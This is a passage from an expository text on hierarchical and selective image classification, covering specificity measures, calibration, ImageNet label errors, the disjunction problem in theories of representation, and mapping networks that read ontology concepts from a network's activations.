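*Hedging Your Bets* (Deng, Krause and colleagues, 2012) starts from the observation that any classifier can achieve perfect accuracy by answering "entity" every time. "Entity" is the root of WordNet's noun hierarchy and, like "thing" in the six-label ontology, it covers every label, so its summed score is always 1. A program that chose how general to be based only on accuracy would therefore always answer "entity".

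Their remedy was to reward information. A correct answer $v$ earns $r_v = \log_2 |L| - \log_2 |L(v)|$ bits, where $|L|$ is the number of labels on the whole list, and a wrong answer earns nothing. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2024), in *Hierarchical Selective Classification*, put the same quantity on a scale from 0 to 1. They call it coverage, but it is a measure of specificity:

$$\phi(v) = 1 - \frac{\log |L(v)|}{\log |L|}$$

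For "dog" this is $1 - \log 2 / \log 6 = 0.61$, and for "animal" it is $1 - \log 3 / \log 6 = 0.39$.

| Answer | Labels beneath it | Score | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| beagle | 1 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| dog | 2 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| animal | 3 | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| thing | 6 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The measure depends on the label list. "Vehicle" gets 1.00 in the six-label ontology because "dog sled" is the only vehicle on the list. In ImageNet, "mammal" covers 218 labels and gets 0.22. The measure also treats all distinctions as equally valuable, but a doctor would not. Goren and colleagues imagine a brain scan for which a classifier gives 0.33 to each of three malignant tumour types. The total score for "malignant" is then 0.99, and knowing that the tumour is malignant matters much more than knowing its type.

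Deng and colleagues' program picks the answer with the largest value of $(r_v + \lambda)\,p_v$, where $\lambda$ sets the weight on being right relative to being informative. For the husky photograph, $\lambda = 0$ gives 0.88 for "beagle", 1.01 for "dog" and 0.85 for "animal", so the program answers "dog". At $\lambda = 1$, "animal" narrowly has the largest value, and at $\lambda = 6$, "thing" does. The program searches for the $\lambda$ that just reaches a target accuracy on labelled photographs. More generally, the best answer depends on the grading scheme, and *To Each Metric Its Decoding* (2025) derives decision rules for a range of schemes using only the label scores.

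The 2012 classifiers were weak by current standards, with ordinary top labels right 41.5% of the time on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. With a target of 90% accuracy, the program gave a specific label for 28% of images, an intermediate concept for 55% and "entity" for 17%. Even though the classifier's top label was usually wrong, its output could still be used to describe most images correctly and fairly informatively.

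Deng and colleagues also removed five classes from training, three of them dog breeds, and then showed the program pictures of those classes. It often found a correct broader concept, although no correct label existed. This works for an unlisted breed because it is still a dog, but the only true answer for a teapot with the six-label list is "thing".

### The climbing rule

Goren and colleagues use a simpler procedure that starts from the top label:

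1. Adjust the scores by temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores by a $T$ chosen on labelled photographs.
2. Add up the scores for every concept in the hierarchy.
3. Start at the top label.
4. If the current answer's score is below a threshold $\theta$, move to its parent, and repeat until the score reaches $\theta$.

With a threshold of $\theta = 0.6$, the answer for the husky photograph moves up from the incorrect "beagle" (0.34) to "dog" (0.64). The answer becomes "animal" at $\theta = 0.8$ and "thing" at $\theta = 0.9$. It stays "beagle" only if the threshold is 0.34 or lower.

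An alternative to climbing is to return the most specific concept anywhere in the hierarchy whose score passes the threshold. For another photograph, with scores of 0.36 for "tabby cat" and 0.32 each for "beagle" and "husky", both rules return "tabby cat" at $\theta = 0.35$. At $\theta = 0.6$, the alternative returns "dog", which has a score of 0.64, while climbing returns "animal". If the picture shows a tabby cat, raising the threshold has changed the alternative's answer from true to false. This can't happen with climbing, because every ancestor of a true answer is also true. But if the picture shows a husky, climbing returns "animal" at the higher threshold, which is true but less specific than "dog".

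Goren and colleagues compared these rules on 1,115 ImageNet classifiers. For each classifier, they plotted the error rate against average specificity as the threshold changed and measured the area under the curve, where smaller is better. Compared with a baseline rule that gives either the top label or the root, climbing reduced the area by 15% on average and the alternative reduced it by 7%. On six classifiers of plant and animal species, climbing reduced it by 24%. For one large network, a threshold of 0.77 lowered the error rate from 13% to 4%, but average specificity fell from 1.00 to 0.80.

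Users will usually want to set a target accuracy rather than a threshold. For each of several thousand labelled photographs, Goren and colleagues' program finds the lowest threshold that would have given a true answer. It sorts these thresholds in ascending order and, for a 95% target, takes the one about 95% of the way up the list. The table shows the resulting average specificity alongside that of Deng and colleagues' method. The last column converts the figures for climbing into a number of labels, $1000^{1-\phi}$.

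| Target accuracy | Specificity, climbing | Specificity, 2012 method | Labels left open, climbing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.87 | 0.88 | 2.5 |
| 95% | 0.76 | 0.74 | 5 |
| 99% | 0.40 | 0.22 | 63 |
| 99.5% | 0.26 | 0.13 | 166 |

Raising accuracy from 95% to 99% requires much vaguer answers, with the average number of labels left open rising from about five to about 63. Any one classifier will mix exact labels with very vague answers.

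Similar fallbacks are now in practical use. *Deep learning-based hierarchical insect classification using camera trap imagery* (2026) reports that raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.9 increased the accuracy of accepted answers from 0.80–0.87 to 0.85–0.92, depending on the level of the hierarchy. *Instance-preserving graded semantic reporting for surgical action triplets* (2026) applies graded answers to surgical reports, where each entry has several fields and the combination must be correct.

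Goren and colleagues suggest that a classifier's gain from climbing might indicate how well it captures the hierarchy. Some of their results fit this. Networks trained by distillation improved the area by a median of about 10% over identical networks trained without it, as one would expect if the scores for wrong labels carry useful information about similarity. CLIP networks with an added last layer trained on ImageNet improved it by more than 40%. But the same CLIP networks did far worse without that layer. Adding it improved the area by 45% on average, although the features were identical. So the measure depends strongly on how the last layer turns features into scores, and a poor result doesn't show that the features lack the hierarchy.

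### What happens when the scores are badly calibrated

A score is calibrated if it matches the chance that the predicted label is right, so labels with a score of 0.9 are correct 90% of the time. Developers check this by grouping labelled photographs by top score and comparing each group's average score with its share of correct predictions. Davis gives the example of a US Air Force target classifier that was 90% confident but right 25% of the time.

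Changing the temperature shows how bad calibration affects a description. The next table shows the husky photograph's scores at several temperatures and the result of applying the climbing rule to each set with $\theta = 0.75$. A low temperature imitates an overconfident network, and a high temperature imitates an underconfident one.

| Temperature | beagle | dog | animal | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
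| 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 1.00 | beagle |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.96 | dog |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.85 | animal |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.72 | thing |
| no limit | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.50 | thing |

The six labels keep the same order at every finite temperature, so neither the top label nor the classifier's accuracy would change. The description still changes with temperature, from giving a false breed to giving nothing. At the low, overconfident extreme, the top label takes the entire score, so the sums reflect only that label. At the high extreme, all labels score equally, so each concept's score is its share of the label list and depends on the ontology rather than the network.

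Temperature scaling can correct a network that is too confident overall, but it has limits when scores are added together. Developers usually judge calibration by the top score alone, but Davis notes that adding scores requires all of them to be calibrated, which is difficult to achieve. Small errors also add up. If each of ImageNet's 522 artifact labels scores 0.0002 too high, the total for "artifact" is about 0.10 too high. Hinton and colleagues warned that training hardly constrains the lowest raw scores, which could therefore be mostly noise. *Trust the uncertain teacher* (2026) argues that ordinary training can make a teacher network so overconfident that its scores no longer show how the wrong labels relate to one another, even after temperature scaling.

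Choosing the threshold from labelled photographs partly corrects for overconfidence, because an overconfident network gets a higher threshold. In the first row of the table, $\theta = 0.9$ would be enough to get "dog". This stops working when the top score rounds to 1 for nearly every photograph, since no threshold can then separate good answers from bad ones. The method's accuracy guarantee also depends on new photographs resembling the labelled ones. If the network gives "sofa" the highest score for a photograph of a husky, no temperature or threshold can produce "animal", because the only broader labels above "sofa" are "furniture" and "thing".

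### How far mistakes stray

The hierarchy can also measure how bad a wrong label is. Shi, Gare and colleagues (2024), in *LCA-on-the-Line*, use the lowest common ancestor of the predicted label $\hat y$ and the correct label $y$. They define the information in a concept as $I(v) = -\log_2 (|L(v)|/|L|)$, and the distance as

$$D(\hat y, y) = I(y) - I(\text{LCA}(\hat y, y))$$

For two labels this reduces to $\log_2$ of the number of labels under their lowest common ancestor. A husky labelled "beagle" has a distance of $\log_2 2 = 1$, one labelled "tabby cat" has 1.58, and one labelled "sofa" has 2.58. A classifier's LCA distance is the average over its mistakes only, so a network can have a good LCA distance with poor accuracy, or even zero accuracy if it always predicts the nearest wrong label.

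Other versions count steps in the hierarchy. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) counts the ranks from the true answer up to the lowest group that also contains the prediction. If the true answer is a frog family, another frog family scores 1 and a mouse scores 3. This count can give a correct but general answer the same score as a wrong one. For a husky, "dog" and "beagle" both score 1. *ProHOC* (2025) separates them by also counting the steps from the shared group down to the prediction, which are zero for "dog" and one for "beagle".

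Shi and colleagues wanted to know whether networks that make milder mistakes also cope better with unfamiliar pictures. The idea is that a network which recognizes ostriches by their long legs and necks will confuse them with flamingos or cranes, while one that relies on grass will confuse them with lions. Legs and necks are still there in a sketch of an ostrich, but the grass may not be. They took 75 existing networks, 36 trained on ImageNet labels and 39 trained on images with text, and measured each one's accuracy and LCA distance on ImageNet. They then measured accuracy on five other test sets: newly collected photographs similar to ImageNet's (v2), sketches, artistic renditions (R), photographs selected because a ResNet misclassified them (A), and ObjectNet, another set of photographs that differs markedly from ImageNet. These are the correlations with accuracy on each set, ignoring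 sign:

| Networks | Measured on ImageNet | v2 | Sketch | R | A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 75 | accuracy | 0.980 | 0.275 | 0.140 | 0.094 | 0.522 |
| All 75 | LCA distance | 0.582 | 0.903 | 0.883 | 0.839 | 0.956 |
| 39 with text | accuracy | 0.998 | 0.927 | 0.923 | 0.761 | 0.972 |
| 39 with text | LCA distance | 0.978 | 0.921 | 0.931 | 0.832 | 0.968 |
| 36 labels only | accuracy | 0.998 | 0.908 | 0.895 | 0.723 | 0.949 |
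| 36 labels only | LCA distance | 0.988 | 0.893 | 0.877 | 0.741 | 0.953 |

Most of LCA distance's advantage over plain accuracy comes from comparing the two families of networks with each other. It predicts clearly better in the first two rows on every set but v2, but the other four rows show that plain accuracy predicts about as well within either family. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels gets 73% on ImageNet and 32% on ObjectNet, while a CLIP network built on the same design gets 58% and 40%. Shi and colleagues suspect that training on ImageNet inflates the first family's accuracy there. LCA distance is useful because it isn't distorted in the same way (6.54 for the ResNet and 6.33 for CLIP). But with two clusters of networks, any measure that ranks the families correctly will get much of its correlation from that one difference.

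For more direct evidence, Shi and colleagues trained new last layers for six networks. They rewarded scores that followed WordNet's distances, then blended each new layer with an ordinarily trained one. Accuracy on artistic renditions rose by 6.0 points for a ResNet-50 and by 1.0 to 1.9 points for the other five, with no loss on ImageNet. They also replaced WordNet with hierarchies computed by clustering networks' features. With these, LCA distance still correlated with accuracy on the four harder sets, at 0.66 to 0.93 on average, but less strongly than with WordNet. Apparently a hand-written hierarchy helps, but a reasonable grouping of similar classes is enough for much of the effect.

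### Hierarchy in the representations

Output scores come from the last layer, and a network could produce mild mistakes without grouping animals together anywhere inside it. Recent studies of internal structure have had mixed results. *The Loss Kernel* (2025) measures how a network's errors on different images rise and fall together under small changes to its weights. A map of ImageNet images built from these measurements clearly shows WordNet's main branches.

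Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, found the upper levels much weaker. They showed people three images at a time and asked for the odd one out, then checked which image each network's representations placed furthest from the other two. When two images came from the same class and one from another, ViT-L, an ImageNet-style classifier, matched people's choices 94% of the time. When all three came from broadly different categories, the smaller ViT-B matched them 36% of the time, barely above the one third expected from guessing, and the best unmodified network 57%. People agreed with one another 62% of the time on these sets. ViT-B's representations placed lizards close to some plants and fruits because of similar textures, colours or backgrounds.

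Muttenthaler and colleagues found that ViT-B agreed with people about similarities within a single category only 46% of the time, while people agreed with one another 66% of the time. They describe the networks more favorably than these figures suggest, saying they are good at fine similarities, such as those between dog breeds, and poor at broad ones. The classifiers learned the boundaries between classes well, which is what their training rewards.

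The husky's 0.85 for "animal" can be a reliable guide to what is in the picture even if the network has no representation that separates animals from everything else, because the scores are added up outside the network. The sum would be reliable if the network recognized dogs and cats separately and confused them mostly with each other. A high score for "dog" could likewise be reliable without the network representing dogs as a group, although networks seem more likely to group breeds than to group all animals.

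Fine-tuning can add the missing upper levels. Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted a model to people's odd-one-out choices, used it to label ten million triplets of ImageNet images, and fine-tuned the networks on those triplets. ViT-B's agreement with people on the broad triplets rose from 36% to 66%, and its representations of lizards moved away from those of fruit and towards those of other animals.

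## Why a wrong label can lead to a true description

A classifier may label a husky "beagle" because the breeds look alike, but the description "dog" is still true because the ontology groups both breeds under it. A wrong label can also lead to a true description for reasons that have much less to do with what the network recognized, such as mistakes in ImageNet's own labels.

### Near relatives, other objects and faulty references

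The wrong label may be closely related to the right one, like "beagle" for a husky. Any class that covers both, such as "dog", is then true of the picture. Which labels count as close enough is partly a choice. Olmo, Sengupta and Kambhampati (2020), in *Not all Failure Modes are Created Equal*, measured closeness by distance in WordNet and also by asking 50 people how reasonable each confusion would be. They give mistaking a dog for an airplane as an example of an error that perplexes people, but WordNet assigns even that pair some similarity because it connects all nouns. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, notes that mistaking a leopard for a cheetah may seem less bad than mistaking it for an elephant, but that one could also count all misclassifications as equally bad. Ordinary training treats them as equally bad.

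The predicted label may instead fit another object in the picture, as "desktop computer" did for the photograph with the reference label "desk". Volkov and colleagues show a photograph with the reference label "barbershop" that also contains a wall clock, a vase and a television. ImageNet's scoring would count "wall clock" as a mistake, although that label and any more general description derived from it are true of the picture.

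Sometimes the reference label is wrong. One ImageNet photograph is labeled "pier" but shows a suspension bridge. Another is labeled "Saharan horned viper" but shows a sidewinder, a different snake that looks almost identical to non-experts. Volkov and colleagues identified the snake by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. A reference label can also be too narrow. "Laptop" and "notebook computer" are separate ImageNet classes, so under the original labels a classifier can lose a point for choosing the other synonym.

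Finally, a description can be true just because it is broad. A class as broad as WordNet's "physical entity" applies to practically any photograph, whatever labels the classifiers output. A husky is a physical entity even if one network labels it "sofa" and another labels it "park bench".

Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, give an idea of how common some of these cases are. They sorted the mistakes of an ImageNet classifier with 78.67% accuracy into five kinds. These are the totals for the 400 images in their two experiments:

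| Apparent reason for the wrong label | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Similar appearance | 187 | 47% |
| Only part of the object considered | 98 | 25% |
| Another object in the picture | 53 | 13% |
| Context | 45 | 11% |
| Wrong reference label | 17 | 4% |

Things that look alike often belong to closely related classes, but not always. The second and fourth kinds are less promising for an ontology. In one picture, the dome of a restaurant apparently resembled the canopy of a rickshaw, and the most specific class covering both will be very broad. In another, the classifier output "shower curtain" for a bathroom with no curtain. The shares are rough because Shen and Huang inferred the reasons by looking at the pictures, and because "similar appearance" made up 38% of the images in the first experiment but 56% in the second.

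Their main experiment is more informative. Online workers saw a photograph and its correct label, and had to pick the classifier's wrong label from five options. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Workers who saw nothing else succeeded 81% of the time in the first experiment and 73% in the second. Workers who also saw heatmaps meant to explain the classifier's decision did worse, at 73% and 63%. The task was fairly easy because the other four options were random ImageNet labels, but the wrong labels evidently had some visible connection to the pictures, which an ontology could help describe.

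### How often ImageNet's own label is wrong

Shen and Huang's figure of 4% for wrong reference labels is almost certainly too low. The newest audit, Guo's *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), uses two independent relabellings of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. One is by Volkov and colleagues. The other, ReaL, comes from *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), in which raters accepted or rejected labels that a group of models had proposed. After excluding images on which annotators were unsure, Guo finds that 11.1% of the original labels are wrong by the first relabelling and 15.7% by the second. For 86% of images, the two relabellings agree on whether the original label is right.

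Guo then looked only at photographs that classifiers get "wrong", meaning that their top label differs from ImageNet's. With Volkov and colleagues' labels as the truth, the results were:

| Photographs kept | Share of all photographs | Reference label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 11.1% |
| One ResNet-50 fails | about 25% | 28% |
| Four models all fail | 10.8% | 41.4% |
| 66 classifiers all fail | 3.8% | 61% |

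The proportion rises because a correctly labelled photograph is likely to drop out as soon as one good classifier gets it right, while a mislabelled one tends to stay. In the last row, another 26% of the photographs have a correct reference label but show several listed objects. For 71%, at least one of the 66 classifiers output a label for something in the picture. Only 11% show what one would expect, a single, correctly labelled object that no classifier recognized.

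This matters for symbolic mirroring. When ResNet and AlexNet both predict a label that differs from the reference label, the reference is probably wrong in about three cases out of ten. The proportion could be lower when the two networks also differ from each other, because agreement between them is stronger evidence that the reference is wrong.

In August 2026, Volkov and colleagues relabelled the photographs and sorted the roughly 12% with wrong labels into three groups. In 2,763 photographs, there is one kind of object from the label list, but the label names a different one. Another 1,387 show several listed kinds, none of which matches the label, and 1,886 show nothing from the list. EVA-02, the strongest classifier they tested, output a correct label for 36% of the first group and 30% of the second, so it was right on about 1,400 photographs whose reference label was wrong.

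A label that counts as right can also lead to a false description. EVA-02's accuracy barely changed when the new labels replaced the old ones (91.33% and 91.38% on the photographs that contain a listed object). Given its accuracy on each group of images, this is possible only if it repeated the wrong reference label on at least about 1,370 of the 4,150 photographs in the first two groups. It had presumably learned some of the labellers' mistakes from the training images.

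Earlier audits point the same way, although they count different things:

- *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), an earlier partial relabelling by the same team, covers 625 classes and finds that about 5% of the images have no correct label on the list.
- *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) examines 676 apparent mistakes of a classifier with 89.5% accuracy. Earlier reviewers had never judged 221 of these answers. A panel of five people decided that in 140 of the 221, the classifier's answer was correct or the reference label was wrong.
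- *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes a blind review of 934 images that software had flagged because a model's output contradicted the label, mixed with 1,000 images it had not flagged. The reviewers found problems in 386 of the flagged images (41%) and 160 of the others (16%). Among the flagged images, a different label was the right one in 165, two labels both fitted in 122, and neither fitted in 99.
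- In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, the best models have an error rate of about 11% by the original labels and 9% by ReaL. Raters judged a significant fraction of the remaining "mistakes" to be correct answers.

Even among images that software had flagged as suspicious, the reviewers in the 2021 review upheld the original label 59% of the time. Faulty reference labels explain many of the true descriptions that start from a label counted as wrong, but most labels counted as wrong are in fact wrong.

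### The survey of 24 people

Martie and colleagues surveyed 24 people to find out whether the unified descriptions were true, using the version of their program that combines ResNet and AlexNet. The participants were three of the paper's authors and 21 volunteers recruited over a company channel. Each participant saw 40 pictures with their unified descriptions, ten drawn at random from each of four categories, and clicked "agree" or "disagree" to show whether each description fitted something in its picture.

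| Category | Agreed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | 222 of 240 | 92.5% |
| Furniture | 209 of 240 | 87% |
| Electronics | 205 of 240 | 85.4% |
| Food | 203 of 240 | 84.5% |
| All | 839 of 960 | 87% |

This is the evidence for their claim that symbolic mirroring can reveal knowledge encoded in the classifiers.

The result is good news for anyone who wants true descriptions. Three of the 24 participants were authors, but they can't have changed the result much. Even if all three had agreed with everything, the other 21 would still have agreed 86% of the time. However, the question was worded generously, since a description only had to fit something in the picture. "Furniture" would count if there were a chair in the corner.

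The significance test doesn't help much because, as with the unification rate, half is the wrong baseline. Martie and colleagues compared the answers with an even split between "agree" and "disagree" and found p ≤ 0.001 overall and in every category. But a program that ignored the photograph and answered "food family" for every picture in the food category would do extremely well. The 960 answers also aren't independent, because each participant gave 40 of them and different participants could judge the same picture. This is a smaller problem, since 87% would be well above half even with only 40 independent answers.

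### How many of the labels were wrong

The conclusion about encoded knowledge depends on descriptions that came from two wrong labels. But when two labels differ, one of them may be right, and then every class above it in the ontology is automatically true of the picture. The survey does not separate these cases.

Martie and colleagues don't report how often one of the labels was right, but a minimum follows from the classifiers' published accuracies, on the assumption that those accuracies held for the study's 950 images. ResNet's 77.11% would then be about 733 correct answers, and AlexNet's 54.92% about 522. When the two networks output the same label, both are right or both are wrong, so the whole difference between them must come from the 369 disagreements. If ResNet alone was right in $r$ of these and AlexNet alone in $a$, then

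$$r - a = 950 \times (0.7711 - 0.5492) \approx 211$$

Since $a$ can't be negative, only ResNet's label was right in at least 211 of the 369 disagreements, or 57%, so both labels were wrong in at most 158.

The bound applies to all disagreements, but the survey drew only on the 159 that the program unified. If those were typical, ResNet's label was correct in at least 91 of them. Nearly all 159 could still have been pairs of wrong labels, but only if the program almost never unified a pair containing a right label, which would be strange.

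Suppose they were typical, and participants accepted every description for which one label was right. The table shows what share of the remaining descriptions participants must have accepted to reach 87% overall, for three possible values of $a$.

| AlexNet alone right | ResNet alone right | Neither right | Acceptance when neither was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 211 | 158 (43%) | 71% |
| 25 | 236 | 108 (29%) | 57% |
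| 50 | 261 | 58 (16%) | 20% |

The figures in the last column would be higher if people sometimes rejected a description even though one label was right. The survey can't narrow down the wide range in which they could fall. Getting "mammal" from "ox" and "arctic fox" may be a typical success or a lucky one. Martie and colleagues could find out by splitting the 159 pairs into those with a right label and those without, and reporting the survey results for each group.

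### A control with borrowed descriptions

To separate success from chance, a survey would need descriptions that are equally plausible in style but have no connection to the picture. It could work like this:

1. Take photographs for which both classifiers' labels are wrong, according to corrected labels such as Volkov and colleagues'.
2. Give each photograph its own unified description and one borrowed from another photograph in the same category, so that a food picture borrows from a food picture.
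3. Show both kinds in random order to people who don't know which is which and had no part in the research.
4. Subtract the acceptance rate of the borrowed descriptions from that of the real ones.

As in the shuffle test for the unification rate, descriptions have to be borrowed within a category. "Mammal" is false of most pictures of electronics, but it fits many animal pictures. It covers at least 53% of ImageNet's animal labels (218 of at most 410). If the study's animal pictures were spread evenly over those labels, a program that always answered "mammal" would be right about more than half of them. "Food family" would do no better than a borrowed description, since it fits every food picture. "Listening device" would probably do much better, because most electronics aren't listening devices.

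Much of this no longer needs a survey. For validation images, a program could check whether a description covers any of the corrected labels, and repeat this for thousands of borrowed descriptions. People would still have to judge relations such as "quilt lays on furniture crib", because a list of the objects in a picture doesn't show how they are arranged.

A clear gain over borrowed descriptions would mean that even two wrong labels carry information about the individual photograph. This would be a finding about the classifiers' outputs, but not about their internal workings.

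### The disjunction problem

In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) point out that someone who mistakes a cat for a skunk may still have the concept of a cat. By the same reasoning, ResNet may have learned something about foxes even though it labeled one "ox." Martie and colleagues go further and treat the label as loosely correct, because an ox, like a fox, is a mammal. This kind of reasoning faces a long-standing objection that philosophers call the disjunction problem.

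The disjunction problem arises for theories on which a mental state is about whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* uses the example of a state that dogs normally cause, but that a fox seen at a distance in poor light also causes. We want to say that the person has mistaken the fox for a dog. But if the state is about whatever causes it, it could just as well mean "dog or fox", and then the person has made no mistake. The same applies to every new cause, so no state is ever in error. Jerry Fodor gave the problem its best-known form in 1984 and returned to it in 1990. *What does it mean to represent?* (2022) cites Fodor's 1990 work and a 1986 paper by Fred Dretske for the idea that true representations can misrepresent.

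The argument is easy to put in symbols. Let $T$ be the set of things that trigger a state, and $C$ the set of things that the state is about. The errors are the things in $T$ that are not in $C$:

$$E = T \setminus C$$

If we may choose $C$ after seeing $T$, we can always make it large enough that $E$ is empty.

ResNet's label was still wrong, because English speakers use "ox" to mean ox. The difficulty is with the "view", Martie and colleagues' word for the knowledge behind the label, because nobody has decided what a view is about. If we say the view is about oxen when the picture shows an ox, but about mammals when it shows some other mammal, we can also say it is about animals when the picture shows a lizard and about things when it shows a teapot.

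The converge algorithm doesn't use the photograph to choose a description, so its result can still be false. For example, if two networks labelled a husky "sofa" and "park bench", the six-label ontology would give "furniture". The problem arises in interpreting the result, when someone sees that "mammal" is true and concludes from this that the network had recognised a mammal.

In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) raise the disjunction problem against a more ambitious claim, that large models are converging on a shared representation of reality. Researchers support this claim by showing that different models treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. Landau and Keren answer that such correlations can't determine what an internal state represents, because any such state correlates with many things. One would also have to identify the part of the network that carries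 the content and explain how it contributes to success and failure at a task.

### Replies to the problem

One reply is that only causes operating under normal conditions, such as good light and a clear view, determine what a state means. A fox mistaken for a dog at dusk then doesn't affect the meaning. Fodor objected that the state might equally well mean "dog in good light", or mean one thing by day and another at dusk. The reply is also weak for image classifiers, because they make mistakes even on clear, well-lit photographs.

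A more popular reply appeals to function. Feser (2010) explains Dretske's version with a faulty doorbell. When it rings by itself, the ringing still means that someone is at the door, because the doorbell's function is to indicate that. People gave the doorbell its function, but evolution can supply functions too. Dretske's example is a marine bacterium with a magnetic sensor. In the northern hemisphere, following the Earth's field takes it down to water with little oxygen, which it needs. A bar magnet can draw it up to water that kills it. The sensor has made an error if its function is to indicate safe water, but it has worked correctly if its function is to indicate the direction of the magnetic field.

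That ambiguity is why Fodor thought functions were no help. Shapiro (1992) quotes the complaint that "piling on the teleology just doesn't help with the disjunction problem", and replies that this complaint depends on assuming the relation between a state and its object must be causal. Sober, Shapiro and Roche (2018), in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning*, identify circumstances in which natural selection would favour a belief with the content "X" over one with the content "X or Y". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no approach is commonly agreed to work.

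Dretske held that learning can create functions, as evolution does, so his account can also cover classifiers, which learned but didn't evolve. On this account, if a teacher trains a pupil to respond to dogs, responding to anything else after training is an error. Fodor objected that there is no clear moment when learning ends. He also argued that a fox would have triggered the response if one had appeared during training, so perhaps the pupil learned "dog or fox".

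Both objections are weaker for a classifier than for a child. A classifier's training ends when the developers stop adjusting the weights. If a picture labeled "fox" had triggered the response "dog" during training, the algorithm would have adjusted the weights to make that response less likely. But this correction works only for categories that the training labels distinguish correctly. If enough photographs of suspension bridges were labeled "pier", the classifier would learn to respond "pier" to both piers and suspension bridges, and the disjunction problem would return.

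The learning account also gives the wrong result for Martie and colleagues' case. Training rewarded ResNet for telling oxen from foxes, never for recognizing mammals. On this account, the function of whatever produced "ox" was therefore to respond to oxen, and responding to another animal was simply an error.

Others look at how a state is used rather than where it came from. *Teleosemantics* illustrates this with monkeys that climb trees when they hear one alarm call and look up when they hear another. The first call means "leopard" because climbing a tree is the right response to a leopard. Landau and Keren favour a theory by Nicholas Shea that combines use with learning. In symbolic mirroring, a theory based on use supports interpreting the program's output as "primate" if a planning program receives it and acts accordingly. That meaning is then a fact about the whole system, including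 the ontology and the planner. To attribute "primate" to ResNet itself, one would have to find something inside ResNet that uses it. Freiesleben proposes a similar test, in which part of a network represents a concept if it activates for instances of the concept and removing it eliminates the concept's role in the prediction.

Fodor's solution was that foxes trigger the "dog" state only because dogs do, while dogs would trigger it even if foxes didn't, so the state is about dogs. Critics answered that a drug or an electrode could trigger the same state even if dogs didn't. Researchers can similarly trigger a state in a neural network by setting its internal activity directly.

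### Requiring specificity

Under any theory, limiting how broad a description may be is enough to make error possible again. Suppose an internal state of a six-label classifier becomes active for 100 photographs, of which 80 show beagles, 15 huskies, four tabby cats and one a sofa. Specificity again runs from 0 (the description covers every label) to 1 (it covers a single label).

| What the state is taken to mean | Errors in 100 | Specificity |
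|---|---|---|
| beagle | 20 | 1.00 |
| dog | 5 | 0.61 |
| animal | 1 | 0.39 |
| beagle, husky, tabby cat or sofa | 0 | 0.23 |
| thing | 0 | 0.00 |

Without a minimum specificity, one can always choose a row without errors. If the description must have a specificity of at least 0.3, it can cover no more than three of the six labels, and at least one of the 100 photographs must be an error. The ontology also restricts the choice, because it has no class for "beagle, husky, tabby cat or sofa". An author could add one, so the ontology and the minimum both need to be fixed before anyone looks at the results.

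The same rule would improve the survey. Researchers could choose a minimum specificity in advance and count every broader description as a failure, even if it is true. For example, "mammal", at 0.22 on ImageNet's list, might be too broad.

Specificity is not enough to choose between the remaining rows. "Beagle" with 20 errors, "dog" with five and "animal" with one are all consistent with the same 100 photographs. To choose "dog", one would want to know, for instance, whether the network still responds the same way to breeds outside its training set, and whether changing the state changes its scores for all dogs or only for beagles.

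## Reading ontology concepts from activity inside the network

Finding out whether a network represents "dog" or only "beagle" requires looking at the layers before the output. Each neuron in these layers computes a number, called its activation, for the image being classified. Even a modest network computes thousands of activations per image, and none is labeled with what it represents. In *Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies towards Explainable AI* (2021), de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite trained small classifiers on activations to connect them to an ontology's concepts.

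### Trains with a known ontology

The images are drawings of trains. An ontology can define exactly what makes a train belong to each of three types, A, B and C. The drawings vary in the number, size and shape of the wagons, the figures inside them and the thickness of the walls. Fragments of photographs serve as backgrounds, and some pixels are deliberately missing. A separate convolutional network for each type learned from 25,000 drawings to classify whether a train belongs to that type, and each reached about 99% accuracy on 10,000 test drawings.

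De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite wrote the ontology for this purpose. A passenger car is a wagon with at least one circle inside, and a freight wagon contains figures that are not circles. These axioms lead to type B:

- A train with two long wagons, or with three wagons of any length, is a long train.
- A train with two freight wagons is a freight train.
- A train with two passenger cars, or with one long passenger car, is a passenger train.
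- Long freight trains are exactly the trains that are both long and freight.
- Type B trains are exactly the passenger trains and the long freight trains.

The three networks learned only from the labels "type A", "type B" and "type C". Training included no labels for wagons and none of the axioms, so the type B network could have learned any pattern that separates type B from the rest.

### Mapping networks and relevant concepts

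A mapping network is a small classifier that takes activations from a "main" network and outputs whether one concept is present. Building and using one takes four steps:

1. People label several hundred images for the concept, such as "freight train".
2. A program runs these images through the main network and records the activations.
3. The mapping network learns to predict the label from the activations, while the main network's weights stay fixed.
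4. For a new image, the main network runs as usual, and the mapping network turns its activations into a yes or no.

The mapping networks for the trains had either a single neuron or three layers of 10, 5 and 1 neurons. They took in about 10,500 activations from the last part of the main network.

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite expected these networks to work mainly for concepts that matter to the main network's task, which they call relevant. Let $T$ be the ontology's general axioms. A concept $C_1$ is relevant to a concept $C_2$ if there is a set $A$ of simple facts, or negations of simple facts, such that for some individual $x$:

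$$(T, A) \not\models C_2(x)$$
$$(T, A \cup \{C_1(x)\}) \models C_2(x)$$
$$(T, A \cup \{C_1(x)\}) \not\models \bot$$

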